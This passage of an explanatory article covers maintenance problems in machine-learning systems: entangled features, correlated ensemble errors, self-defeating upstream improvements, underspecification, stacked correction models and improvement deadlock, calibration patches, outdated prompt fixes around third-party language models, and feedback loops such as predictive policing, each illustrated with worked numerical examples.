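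Engineers' testimony is least reliable on how often changes cause harm. People talk for years about an update that broke another team's model and took up a week of their time, but they soon forget one that went smoothly. Engineers with long experience will therefore remember many failures whether failures are common or rare. The two papers don't give enough information to tell whether one in ten changes at Google caused harm downstream or one in a thousand.

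## Why a better component can make the system worse

In a model with two features, we can calculate how far a change to one input moves the other feature's weight, though Sculley and colleagues did not do so. Similar arithmetic shows how a more accurate component can make a whole system less accurate, even after engineers retrain everything that depends on it.

### Two features that overlap

Suppose the quantity to predict is the sum of two features, y = x₁ + x₂. Each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the average). Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the average squared difference between w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and y. Here the weights are w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the error is zero.

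If the team removes x₂, the best weight on x₁ is the covariance of x₁ and y divided by the variance of x₁. For quantities that average 0, covariance is the average of their product. It is 1 for x₁ with itself and 0.8 for x₁ with x₂, so

w₁ = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8.

Nobody changed x₁, but its weight has nearly doubled because x₁ now also accounts for the part of x₂ that it can predict. The part it cannot predict leaves an average squared error of 0.36. If the team had removed x₂ and left w₁ at 1, the error would have been 1.

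Now suppose the team keeps both features, but the source of x₁ deteriorates and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the first feature rises to 2, while its covariances with x₂ and y stay the same. At the best weights, the prediction has the same covariance with each feature as y does, which gives two equations:

2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.8

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 1.8

The second equation gives w₂ = 1.8 − 0.8w₁. Substituting this into the first gives 1.36w₁ = 0.36, so w₁ ≈ 0.26 and w₂ ≈ 1.59. Although only x₁ got noisier, the weight on x₂ rose by more than half, because x₂ carries much of the same information and is now more reliable.

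The size of the effect depends on how correlated the features are. If they were uncorrelated, removing x₂ would leave w₁ at 1, and noise in x₁ would halve w₁ without changing w₂. Sculley and colleagues write that no inputs are ever really independent. That may be true, but with a correlation of 0.01, removing x₂ would move w₁ only from 1 to 1.01.

An improvement to one feature can also change the weights without doing harm. Suppose a team trained its model on the noisy x₁, so that its weights are 0.26 and 1.59 and its average squared error is 0.26. The owners of x₁ then remove the noise. Although the features are as entangled as before, the error falls to 0.19 before anyone retrains the model and to zero afterwards. A better component does lasting harm only if something besides entanglement goes wrong.

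### Voting models with shared errors

Sculley and colleagues suggest limiting entanglement by keeping models separate and combining their outputs in an ensemble. But they warn that ensembles often work well because the members make different mistakes, so improving one member can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors overlap more with the others'.

Suppose three spam filters, A, B and C, vote on each email. Each is wrong on 20% of emails, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

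3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

The team then improves A so that it is wrong on only 15% of emails, but B is also wrong on all of those emails. C's errors remain independent of both. On that 15%, A and B form a majority, so the system is wrong whatever C predicts. On another 5%, B is wrong and A is right, so the system is wrong only if C is wrong too, which adds 5% × 0.2 = 1%. The system is now wrong on 16% of emails instead of 10.4%. A's owners test it alone, so they will see only that it makes a quarter fewer mistakes.

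Changing the voting rule does not fix the problem. If the filters are equally likely to be wrong on spam and on ordinary mail, and half the mail is spam, the best rule is now to follow A alone, which gives an error of 15%. The way to benefit from the new A is to replace B. A replacement with a 20% error rate, whose errors are independent of the other filters', would bring the vote's error down to 8.8%.

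In this example B also makes every error that A makes, which is extreme, but some overlap is common, at least among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. This suggests that an update that makes one member more accurate may also make its errors more like the other members', though Kim and colleagues compared different models and didn't follow one through an update.

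Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that for yes-or-no questions, if errors are independent, the most accurate models always make the best ensemble of a given size. Correlation is therefore the only reason that picking the most accurate models can fail. They also worked out how much correlation limits an ensemble. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then even with endlessly many models the error cannot fall below

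Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden normal variables that determine whether each model errs. Among 12 language models answering medical questions, the average ρ was 0.55. With that value and 80% accuracy, the formula gives a floor of about 12.8%, so an unlimited number of such models would do worse than the three independent spam filters.

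When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

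### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave a more general account in *Fixes That Fail*. They represent a system as a diagram with no loops, in which arrows run from each model to the models that use its output. Each model has its own training data, fixed test set and error measure, and teams train the models separately, starting upstream. An update is an improvement if it lowers the model's error on its own test set. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream model then does worse on its own test set, even after engineers retrain all the downstream models by the same method as before.

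Wu and colleagues are interested in damage that remains after retraining, so the retraining condition excludes cases like the shop's repaired click model, whose correct predictions made the ranking model perform worse only until somebody retrained it.

They explain such damage by comparing the downstream model with three hypothetical ones: the best possible model for the task, the best possible model that relies on the upstream output, and the best model that relies on that output and is of the type the team uses, such as a straight line. The figures below are invented.

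| Error rate on the downstream task | Before the upstream update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 5% | 5% |
| Best model using the upstream output | 8% | 7% |
| Best model of the team's type using that output | 10% | 13% |
| Model that the team's training produced | 12% | 14% |

The gap between each row and the next is a separate type of error. The upstream error, the shortfall from relying on the upstream output, falls from 3 points to 2. The downstream approximation error, the shortfall from restricting the type of model, rises from 2 to 6. The downstream estimation error, the shortfall from training on limited data with an imperfect method, falls from 2 to 1. Together, the total shortfall rises from 7 points to 9. So whenever a downstream model gets worse, at least one of the three gaps must have grown. Wu and colleagues describe how each can grow.

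**Upstream error.** The upstream model's test may ignore errors that matter downstream or penalise errors that don't, which Wu and colleagues call loss mismatch. The shop's click model could lower its average error by predicting better for thousands of obscure products while getting slightly worse on the twenty that customers usually buy, and the ranking model would perform worse. Wu and colleagues attribute worse car detection in their own stereo camera experiment to loss mismatch.

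The test may also cover the wrong cases, which Wu and colleagues call distribution mismatch. Suppose an image model learns to represent photographs as lists of numbers that separate cats from dogs. An update makes it more accurate by giving all dogs nearly the same list. A downstream model that uses the lists to identify breeds loses most of the information it needs, and retraining it cannot bring that information back. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, which found that some training techniques improved networks on a standard collection of photographs but made them less useful for other recognition tasks.

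If engineers can recompute the old output from the new one, no information has been lost and the upstream error cannot rise. They can guarantee this by passing both versions downstream, although the extra input may make the downstream model harder to train. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a frozen copy of a signal for consumers to use until somebody has fully checked the new version. They warn that frozen copies go stale and that maintaining several versions costs money.

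Downstream approximation error can grow when the upstream output becomes more accurate in a way that the downstream model is too simple to use. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an upstream model predicts a point on a plane for each item, and a downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. An update moves the points closer to their true positions, but no straight line now separates the classes as well as one did before.

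The same thing can happen when the upstream model outputs one number instead of a point. Suppose three groups of items have true positions 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to pick out the group at 2. The old upstream model places the first two groups correctly but puts the third at 0, so a downstream model with a single cut-off at 1.5 gets every item right. The new upstream model places all three groups correctly, and no single cut-off can separate the middle group from the other two. Separating it takes a more flexible downstream model, such as one with two cut-offs, and retraining by the same method will not produce one.

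Improving an upstream model can make the system worse through downstream estimation error, which occurs when the downstream model is flexible enough but has too few training examples. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the downstream model must use six labelled points to learn a quadratic curve that separates two classes. The best curve separates the classes both before and after the upstream improvement, but afterwards it has a more complicated shape, and the model trained on six points fails to find it. More data would fix the problem.

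When a model takes inputs from two upstream models, the best choice for one of them depends on how the other behaves. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the upstream error into two parts. The upstream compatibility error is the part that would disappear if the second model were the best match for the first, and the rest is the excess upstream error.

Suppose the shop has two fraud filters, and a third component removes a click when both filters flag it. Out of 100 clicks, 50 are fraudulent, and both filters flag all of them. The first filter also flags 20 honest clicks, and the second flags 10 different honest ones. No honest click gets two flags, so the system makes no mistakes. The first filter's owners then reduce its false alarms from 20 to 5, but those 5 are among the 10 that the second filter flags. The system now removes five honest clicks. Retraining the third component cannot help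 if it receives only the flags, because those five clicks have the same two flags as the fraudulent ones.

The spam filters were another case of this. Wu and colleagues draw a version in which the updated model becomes identical to the other upstream model, so the downstream model loses whatever the old version added. They admit that their drawings may seem contrived, but argue that models trained on related outcomes could easily affect each other in this way. For example, a customer can buy an advertised product only after clicking the ad, so a model that predicts clicks and one that predicts purchases learn from closely related data.

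These arguments prove that self-defeating improvements exist, and the accounting of the gaps covers every way a downstream model can get worse, but neither shows how often this happens. Wu and colleagues chose examples that fail, and they write that in practice a better upstream model often helps the models downstream. A team usually can't measure the gaps in a live system, because nobody knows how well the best possible model would do. Wu and colleagues hope that their categories will lead to tools for diagnosing particular cases, and they leave the question of how large the gaps can be to future research.

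### Models that tie on the test

Retraining a component can also disrupt the systems that use it, even if the component gets no better or worse. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models a team gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights.

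One example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, how fast the infection spreads, and D, how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data can be used to estimate that rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.3 when β = 1.3 and D = 1, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%.

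Large networks have far more parameters than an epidemic model, and training leaves far more of them undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The copies were 75.9% accurate on the usual test, give or take 0.1 points. Yet two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of the test images, and for 51% of the images in a harder set that showed everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Copies of a larger, more accurate classifier still disagreed on 6% and 25%, respectively.

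If the shop retrains an image model and its accuracy stays at 75.9%, its owners have no reason to warn anyone, but one in six of the labels it sends to a downstream model may be different. A downstream model that had adapted to the old copy's mistakes will now receive different ones. Retraining the downstream model may be enough, but somebody has to know it is needed. The downstream model may also rely on the image model mainly for unusual cases, where the copies disagree most and the usual test contains few examples.

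D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw that every copy of a model would share. Their example of a shared flaw is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any copy trained on those pictures would probably learn to use the ink, because it helps on the test. Underspecification is harder to catch by testing a single copy, since the next one may behave differently. It may be easier to fix, though, because engineers can add a requirement without giving up accuracy. In a model that predicted kidney injury in hospital patients, the copies differed in how much they relied on the time of day. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the usual test.

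The group also proved a mathematical result for a simplified network whose first layer stays random and whose second layer learns. Two such networks with different random layers have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data, but some small shift in the inputs roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other. The shift has to be chosen to hurt a particular network, so the result shows that equal scores don't guarantee similar performance when the inputs shift, but not that ordinary changes in the data will do this much damage. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary changes, since the group found some sign of underspecification in every application it tried. However, the experiments were meant to detect the problem, and the group did not estimate how many retrained models go on to cause trouble.

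An update that raises a model's average score can also make some of its correct answers wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. They examined five updates to openly available language models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, also found negative flips when language models judged whether documents answered a search query. One update brought the judgements closer to those of human assessors overall, but turned 5.7% of them from right to wrong.

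Flips show that a more accurate version is rarely right everywhere the old version was, so a consumer that relied on particular answers may lose some of them. They do not show that a larger system gets worse, since the new version also corrects many old mistakes. Sometimes the claim of higher accuracy is itself doubtful. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had a more than 5% chance of wrongly claiming to outperform a rival, and warns that differences between seeds add further uncertainty.

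### Training the components together

Self-defeating improvements are possible because each team trains its model to do well on its own test. An obvious solution is to train all the components together on the system's task. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the final error, and it can do this through a chain of models as well as through the layers of one. The cat-and-dog model would then keep the differences between breeds, because losing them would raise the final error. Correcting a spam filter's mistakes on emails that the other filters already get right would barely lower that error, so training would put little weight on them.

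Joint training can therefore remove loss mismatch, distribution mismatch and incompatibility between upstream models, provided that the system has a single task and enough data. It does not create more data or make a simple downstream model more flexible, although the upstream model may learn to produce outputs that suit the downstream one. Wu and colleagues say that joint training does not solve every problem, because several downstream tasks may need different outputs from the same upstream model. Because jointly trained models are tuned to one another, a team that later replaces one may have to retrain them all.

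In large systems it is often unavailable anyway. Wu and colleagues give several reasons:

- A cloud company may own one of the models and not let its customers change it.
- Teams may have built their models with incompatible software, or keep their training data in different data centres.
- A personalisation model may need retraining every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model.
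- An upstream model may have thousands of consumers, and somebody would have to decide how much each one's errors count.
- Some models, such as those made of decision trees, do not change smoothly as their inputs change, so backpropagation cannot pass through them.

The last difficulty is especially common in systems built from language models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that their components are not differentiable, so backpropagation cannot pass gradients from one to the next. A search engine, for example, either returns a document or does not. *BOND* (2025) describes a workaround that slightly alters the inputs to such a component and estimates the gradient from the results. The method has worked on small image and house-price data sets, but it requires some extra computation. Because it needs only the component's inputs and outputs, it could in principle train other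 models around a model that belongs to somebody else, though it would leave that model unchanged.

A company can often adapt another company's model to its own task by training it further, known as fine-tuning, but this only partly overrides the original developer's choices. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses a case in which the developer has limited how a model's output may depend on a particular input. The company doing the fine-tuning can partly undo that limit, but it faces a harder trade-off between its own requirements and performance than it would have without the limit.

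*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for systems of this kind. It trains a separate scoring model for each component to predict which of the component's outputs will lead to better results for the whole system. Engineers can then use that score to improve the component with any suitable method, without running the whole system each time. Across five systems, this approach beat the alternatives by an average of 11.92%.

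Updating components separately with this method takes a lot of coordination. Changing one component can make the same output from an upstream component more or less useful than before, so the program has to adjust the scores again. It also tests each change on the whole system and keeps it only if the overall result improves. Under some mathematical assumptions, the process ends at a point where no change to a single component would help, although changing two at once still might.

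## Models stacked to correct other models

Engineers sometimes build models one at a time, each to correct the mistakes of the one before. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a correction cascade. By building one, engineers can accidentally leave the system at a point where no single change helps, although two changes together would.

### How a cascade grows

Suppose the online shop has a model that predicts how many hours a parcel will take to arrive. The team trained it on mainland deliveries, where it works well. Then the shop starts delivering to nearby islands, where parcels wait for a ferry, and the model's predictions there are ten hours too low on average. The shop has a model for problem A and now needs one for a slightly different problem, A′.

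The team has few island deliveries to learn from and a launch date to meet, so it keeps the first model, the base, unchanged and trains a small correction model. The correction model takes in the base's prediction and a few facts about the order, and learns only the difference between the predicted and actual delivery times. For island orders, it learns to add ten hours. This needs far less data than training a new model would, because the base already accounts for the courier, the distance and the day of the week.

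In December the island predictions drift again, and another team adds a third model to correct the second. Each correction is quick to build and requires no changes to the models below it. But Sculley and colleagues warn that a correction makes later improvements to the model underneath significantly harder to analyse, since engineers have to judge any change to that model by its effect on everything above it.

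(The word "cascade" also has an unrelated use, for systems in which a cheap model answers the easy queries and passes the hard ones to a larger model to save money.)

### Improvement deadlock

In the earlier two-model system, the owners of the base model add ferry timetables to its features, and its island predictions are now only four hours too low instead of ten. The correction model still adds ten hours, so improving the base model makes the system's island predictions worse. They used to be right on average and are now six hours too high.

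To put this generally, let b be the number of hours by which the base was too low when the team trained the correction, so that the correction adds b. If the base changes and is now too low by b′, the system's prediction is too high by b − b′. Its squared error on island orders is therefore

(b − b′)²,

while the base's own squared error is b′². The system's error depends only on how far the base has moved, in either direction. If the base had got worse, from 10 hours too low to 16, the system's squared error would also have been 36. A perfect base, with b′ = 0, would do more damage than the modest improvement did, because the system would then be ten hours out.

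Real deliveries also scatter around the average, which adds a variance to the squared error. An improvement that reduces the scatter can make up for the shift, but only if the reduction is large enough. Suppose the new base cuts the variance from 50 to 25. Its own squared error on island orders falls from 150 to 41, so its owners will be keen to release it. The system's squared error depends on which correction goes with it:

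| | Correction adds 10 hours | Correction adds 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 50 | 86 |
| New base | 61 | 25 |

Changing either model alone makes the predictions worse, and changing both halves the error.

When a third model is added, the teams that own the first two may be unable to improve their models without making the final predictions worse. Suppose the base model's predictions are 10 hours too low, and the correction model adds 13 hours instead of 10 because its training data came from a stormy month. The third model learns to subtract 3, so its output is right. If the second team corrects its model to add 10, the third model still subtracts 3 and customers get predictions 3 hours too low. If the base's owners make their improvement instead, customers get predictions 6 hours too high.

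Sculley and colleagues call this state an improvement deadlock and say that a cascade can produce one, but they give no example. The arithmetic supports this claim if the upper layers stay fixed while a lower one changes, and if they fit the lower one closely. If the original correction had added only 6 hours, improving the base would have reduced the system's error from four hours too low to two hours too high. A correction that fits more closely therefore leaves less room to improve the layer beneath it without making the whole system worse.

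### Retraining the layers in order

The obvious repair is to retrain the correction model on the new base's predictions. It then learns to add 4 hours instead of 10, and the system gets the full benefit of the better base. This makes the deadlock less serious than a self-defeating improvement, which by Wu and colleagues' definition still does harm after retraining. Retraining removes errors caused by a shift in the base's predictions, but it can't restore information that the new base may have lost and the layers above need.

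The teams have to retrain in order, from the bottom up. In the example with three models, the improved base is four hours too low, the second model adds 13 and the third subtracts 3, so the final predictions are six hours too high. If the second team retrains first, its model learns to add 4, and the predictions are three hours too low until the third team retrains. If the third team goes first, its model learns to subtract 9, which makes the predictions right until the second team retrains. The second model then learns to add 4, and the predictions become nine hours too low, which is worse than the original six-hour error.

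Somebody therefore has to coordinate the retraining, which becomes harder with more layers and more owners. Each team needs all the layers below it to recompute their predictions on its old training examples. If four correction layers each retrain once a month on their own schedules, a change to the base model may take up to four months to reach the top layer, and the base may have changed again by then. The base model's owners may not know that anyone has built a correction on it, in which case nobody will ask for retraining.

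Sculley and colleagues offer two solutions. Engineers can add features to the original model that tell the cases apart, such as whether the address is on an island, so that the model learns the corrections in the same training run. Or they can build a separate model for A′. Adding features usually takes fewer resources, but the original model's owners have to take on another team's problem. A separate model needs its own data and upkeep, and the shop chose a correction because it had little data. But with a separate model, improvements to the mainland model can't disturb the island predictions.

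If another company owns the base model, the shop may be unable to add features to it. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, drew on seven industrial projects and noted that reusing an external model makes a system depend on something that other people train separately and that may change over time.

### Stacked corrections with guarantees

Stacking corrections can be useful. Gradient boosting, one of the most widely used techniques for tables of data, consists almost entirely of such corrections. Friedman (2001) developed it into a general method in *Greedy function approximation*, and Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007) set out the steps in *Boosting Algorithms*. The program starts with a constant prediction, often the average. It computes the error left on every training example, fits a small model to those errors, and adds a fraction of that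 model's output to the prediction. It then repeats these steps with the remaining errors. The small model is usually a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions.

With a fraction of 0.1, each tree that isolates the island orders removes a tenth of their remaining error. A prediction that starts 10 hours off is 9 hours off after one such tree, about 3.5 after ten, and less than 0.1 after 44. Engineers have to stop adding trees at some point because later trees begin to fit the noise in the training data.

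A boosted model can therefore contain hundreds of corrections, each fitted to the errors of those before it. It avoids deadlock because one program builds all the trees in order and nobody improves individual trees afterwards. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that changing one tree requires modifying all subsequent trees, and that the trained model is normally frozen. The paper's method lets engineers add or delete training data later, but it has to go through the trees in order and rebuild any branch whose best splitting question has changed. The paper also describes an earlier method, DeltaBoost, which trains each tree on a different part of the data so that the trees depend less on one another, and warns that this may make the model less accurate.

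Freezing the earlier corrections can also make a model larger and less accurate. Johnson and Zhang (2011) devised a "fully-corrective" method that readjusts the existing trees as it adds new ones, and on many of the data sets they tried, it produced smaller and more accurate models than gradient boosting. This supports Sculley and colleagues' advice to learn the corrections within one model, where a single program can adjust all of them.

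Other methods correct a finished model without retraining it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes two such algorithms. The first makes predicted probabilities right on average within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. It looks for a group whose predictions are off on average by more than some tolerance, shifts them by the average error, and searches again, because the shift may have made the predictions for an overlapping group less accurate on average. The second algorithm aims for a stronger property called multicalibration, which also requires predictions to be right at each level within a group, so that among members who receive a prediction of 0.3, the event happens about 30% of the time. It works in the same way, but each shift covers only those members of a group who have similar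 predictions.

The simpler algorithm's search ends because every shift reduces the error by at least a fixed amount. If a group makes up a share μ of the population and its predictions are off by Δ on average, shifting them by Δ lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by μΔ². With a tolerance of 0.05 and no group smaller than a tenth of the population, every shift lowers that distance by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. The distance starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 4,000 shifts, ignoring errors in estimating the averages from a sample.

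Each shift helps because it matches the group's current error, whereas the island correction failed because it matched an error the base model no longer had.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that any existing predictor can be made multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. Their bound allows the average squared error to grow by up to six times the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05 the allowed increase is 0.3, which is not a useful guarantee, because a predictor that always answers one half has an error of at most 0.25. The bound becomes useful only at much smaller tolerances. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) later showed that a simple procedure for reaching multicalibration is also a form of boosting, in which every round lowers the squared error.

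The guarantee closest to everyday patching is for bias bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find groups of people that its model serves badly. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a scheme in which a participant submits a description of a group and a model that does better on it. If held-out data confirm the improvement, the system uses the new model for members of the group and the old one for everybody else. A patch that covers a tenth of all cases and lowers their error by 8 percentage points lowers the overall error by 0.8 points. If the original model's error is 20% and every accepted patch lowers the overall error by at least half a point, there can be at most 40 patches.

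A later patch can undo an earlier one. If one patch covers island orders and a later one covers heavy parcels, the later patch handles heavy parcels bound for the islands. After each new patch, the scheme checks whether any earlier version of the whole system did clearly better on an already patched group. If so, it sends that group back to the earlier version. This works only if every earlier version can still run.

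The theorems depend on several things staying fixed:

- The cases that the system meets have to come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that their method cannot correct errors that come from having collected the wrong data.
- The original model and every accepted patch have to stay as they were when the held-out data confirmed them.
- The company needs enough held-out data. For a thousand submissions, 95% confidence and a guaranteed gain of half a point per accepted patch, the formula asks for about 690 million examples. Proofs like this are usually pessimistic, and the requirement grows only slowly with the number of submissions.

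Protection for small groups is also weak. With the same settings, a patched group that makes up a tenth of the cases could end up 10 points worse than under the best earlier version. The scheme has had little practical testing. The 2022 paper reports one preliminary event, in an undergraduate class, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) discusses the framework as part of the academic literature.

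For maintenance, the important requirement is that the base model stay fixed. Such a patch replaces the base model's output instead of adding to it, so a change to the base model cannot push the patched group off target as it did with the island deliveries. But the whole system can still get worse when the base model improves. Suppose a model that flags late parcels is wrong on 20% of island orders, which are a tenth of the total, and on 5% of the rest. A patch takes over the island orders and is wrong on 8% of them, so the system is wrong on 5.3% of all orders. The base model's owners then release a version that is wrong on 5% of island orders and 6% of the others. Tested on its own, the base model improves from 6.5% error to 5.9%. But the patch still handles the island orders, so only the base model's higher error on the other orders affects the system, whose error rises to 6.2%.

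### A correction layer in wide use

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction layer that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The layer gives the base model's prediction and the other features to a boosted set of trees, which find regions where the predictions are systematically too high or too low. Correcting one region can disturb another, so the layer repeats the process on its own output. On some public data sets it ran for 20 to 35 rounds. Stopping after one round more than doubled the calibration error across subgroups on six of the 11 data sets.

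In live tests on 27 models that already had a simpler correction, 24 did significantly better with the new layer. As a safeguard, the program stops adding rounds as soon as the error on held-out data rises. If the first round raises that error, the program uses the base model's predictions unchanged.

In a wider comparison on 120 models, the layer lowered the main measure of error for 88.7% of them, but a few got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst cases and mostly found mistakes in how teams had defined their data. In some, the training and test examples clearly came from different populations. They warn that the safeguard may not be enough if the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes changes later, so the theorems' condition about a fixed distribution matters in practice. Tax and colleagues compared corrections fitted to the same base model, so they did not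 measure what happens when an old layer stays on top of a new base.

### Patches around a model that somebody else updates

A company that builds on another firm's language model often cannot retrain it, so its engineers correct the model from outside. They may add instructions to the prompt (the text the model receives with each request), filter the output, or have a second model review the drafts. These corrections do not update automatically when the provider releases a new version. The invented examples below show how a correction can remain after the fault it fixed is gone, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

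Suppose the shop's assistant gives customers curt answers, so an engineer adds the instruction "explain every step". The next version of the model explains things well without being told to. If the instruction stays in place, its answers become too long for most customers to read. The instruction causes the same kind of problem as the ten-hour island correction.

An output filter behaves more like a bias-bounty patch, because it replaces answers. Suppose the old model sometimes promised refunds that the shop does not give, so an engineer added a filter that replaces any reply about refunds with a link to the help page. The new model states the refund policy correctly, but customers still get the link.

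Suppose a reviewing model rejects 90% of bad drafts and mistakenly rejects 5% of good ones. If the old model writes 200 bad drafts in every thousand, the reviewer rejects 180 of them and 40 good ones. If the new model writes only ten bad drafts in a thousand, the reviewer rejects nine of them and about 50 good ones. The system has still improved, since fewer bad answers reach customers. But about 85% of the rejections are now wrong, and the reviewer is worth keeping only if a bad answer costs the shop more than about five and a half times as much as losing a good one.

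After each update, engineers could look for outdated patches by running the assistant without each one in turn, as Sculley and colleagues advise for a model's features. This would catch the refund filter, but it can miss patches that compensate for each other. Suppose customers complained about long answers, and somebody added "use no more than 60 words" but left "explain every step" in place. Removing only the word limit brings back the long answers, and removing only the older instruction may leave answers too short to be useful. The new model might do best with neither, but engineers who test one removal at a time would keep both. A tool such as DSPy, which adjusts instructions against the whole system's score, could try removing both together, if the shop has a score that reflects what its customers need.

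## Feedback loops between models and the world

The guarantees for patched models assume that new cases come from the same population as the held-out data, but a model in use can change that population. The shop's click model helps decide which products visitors see, visitors can click only on what they see, and next month's model learns from those clicks. This makes it hard for engineers to predict how a model will behave before they release it, a problem Sculley and colleagues call analysis debt. A model in a direct feedback loop influences the selection of its own training data, while a hidden loop involves two systems that influence each other through the world. Both kinds are harder to notice when teams rarely update their models, because the effects build up slowly.

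### A model that picks its own examples

Suppose the shop has room on a page for one of two lamps. Visitors would click on either lamp 5% of the time, but nobody knows this. The shop tries each lamp on 100 visitors, and by luck the first gets 8 clicks and the second gets 2. The model therefore estimates click rates of 8% and 2%, and from then on the shop shows only the lamp with the higher estimate.

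After 900 more visitors, the first lamp has had about 53 clicks from 1,000 showings, so its estimate has fallen to 5.3% and will settle near 5%. The second lamp's estimate stays at 2% because no new visitor sees it. The loop corrects an overestimate, since the shop keeps showing that product and measuring the result, but it preserves an underestimate. Testing the model on the log won't expose the mistake, because nearly every entry concerns the first lamp, whose estimate is accurate. If the second lamp's true rate were 7%, the shop would lose two clicks per hundred visitors, and the test results would be just as good.

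Now suppose the shop picks a lamp at random for 10% of visitors, so that 5% of all visitors see the second lamp. After 10,000 visitors, that lamp has had about 500 new showings and 25 new clicks, which raises its estimate to 4.5%. After 100,000 visitors, the estimate is about 4.9%. If the second lamp's true click rate were 2%, the shop would lose about 3% of its clicks to the random showings. Bandit algorithms, which balance trying uncertain options against using the best one so far, can reduce that loss. Sculley and colleagues call them the theoretically correct solution, but warn that they don't necessarily scale to the number of choices real systems face.

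### Police patrols

A loop like this can do more harm than freezing an estimate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where police patrol. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records go back into the software.

The group modelled this with an urn containing red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so patrols generally won't be split evenly. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. Allocating patrols in proportion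 to crime would give it 52%.

Reports from residents do not depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop but do not remove it. If one area has twice as much crime as the other, and the software weights residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, then under the group's formula the quieter area gets about 27% of patrols, although it has a third of the crime.

Engineers can correct this feedback loop by discarding some of the officers' records. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, engineers drop 90% of the records of crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those from the other area. If the areas have equal crime rates, they then contribute equally to the data (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). Engineers can filter the input data this way without changing the patrol software.

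Ensign and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on records from Oakland, California. Of the patrols split between the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7%, but the urn model allocated all of them to it. With the remedy, the model's allocation approached the right share. They then simulated a year of patrols 300 times using PredPol, a commercial program. Without the remedy, the results varied widely between runs. With it, they still varied considerably, but around the right value.

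This assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, in which case the remedy may not work. Their study shows what the loop can do under favourable assumptions, but it does not measure what happened in any city.

### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always make a loop worse. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Let θ be a model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from using that model. Retraining then finds the weights with the lowest average loss (the measure of error) on the data that the last model produced:

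θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

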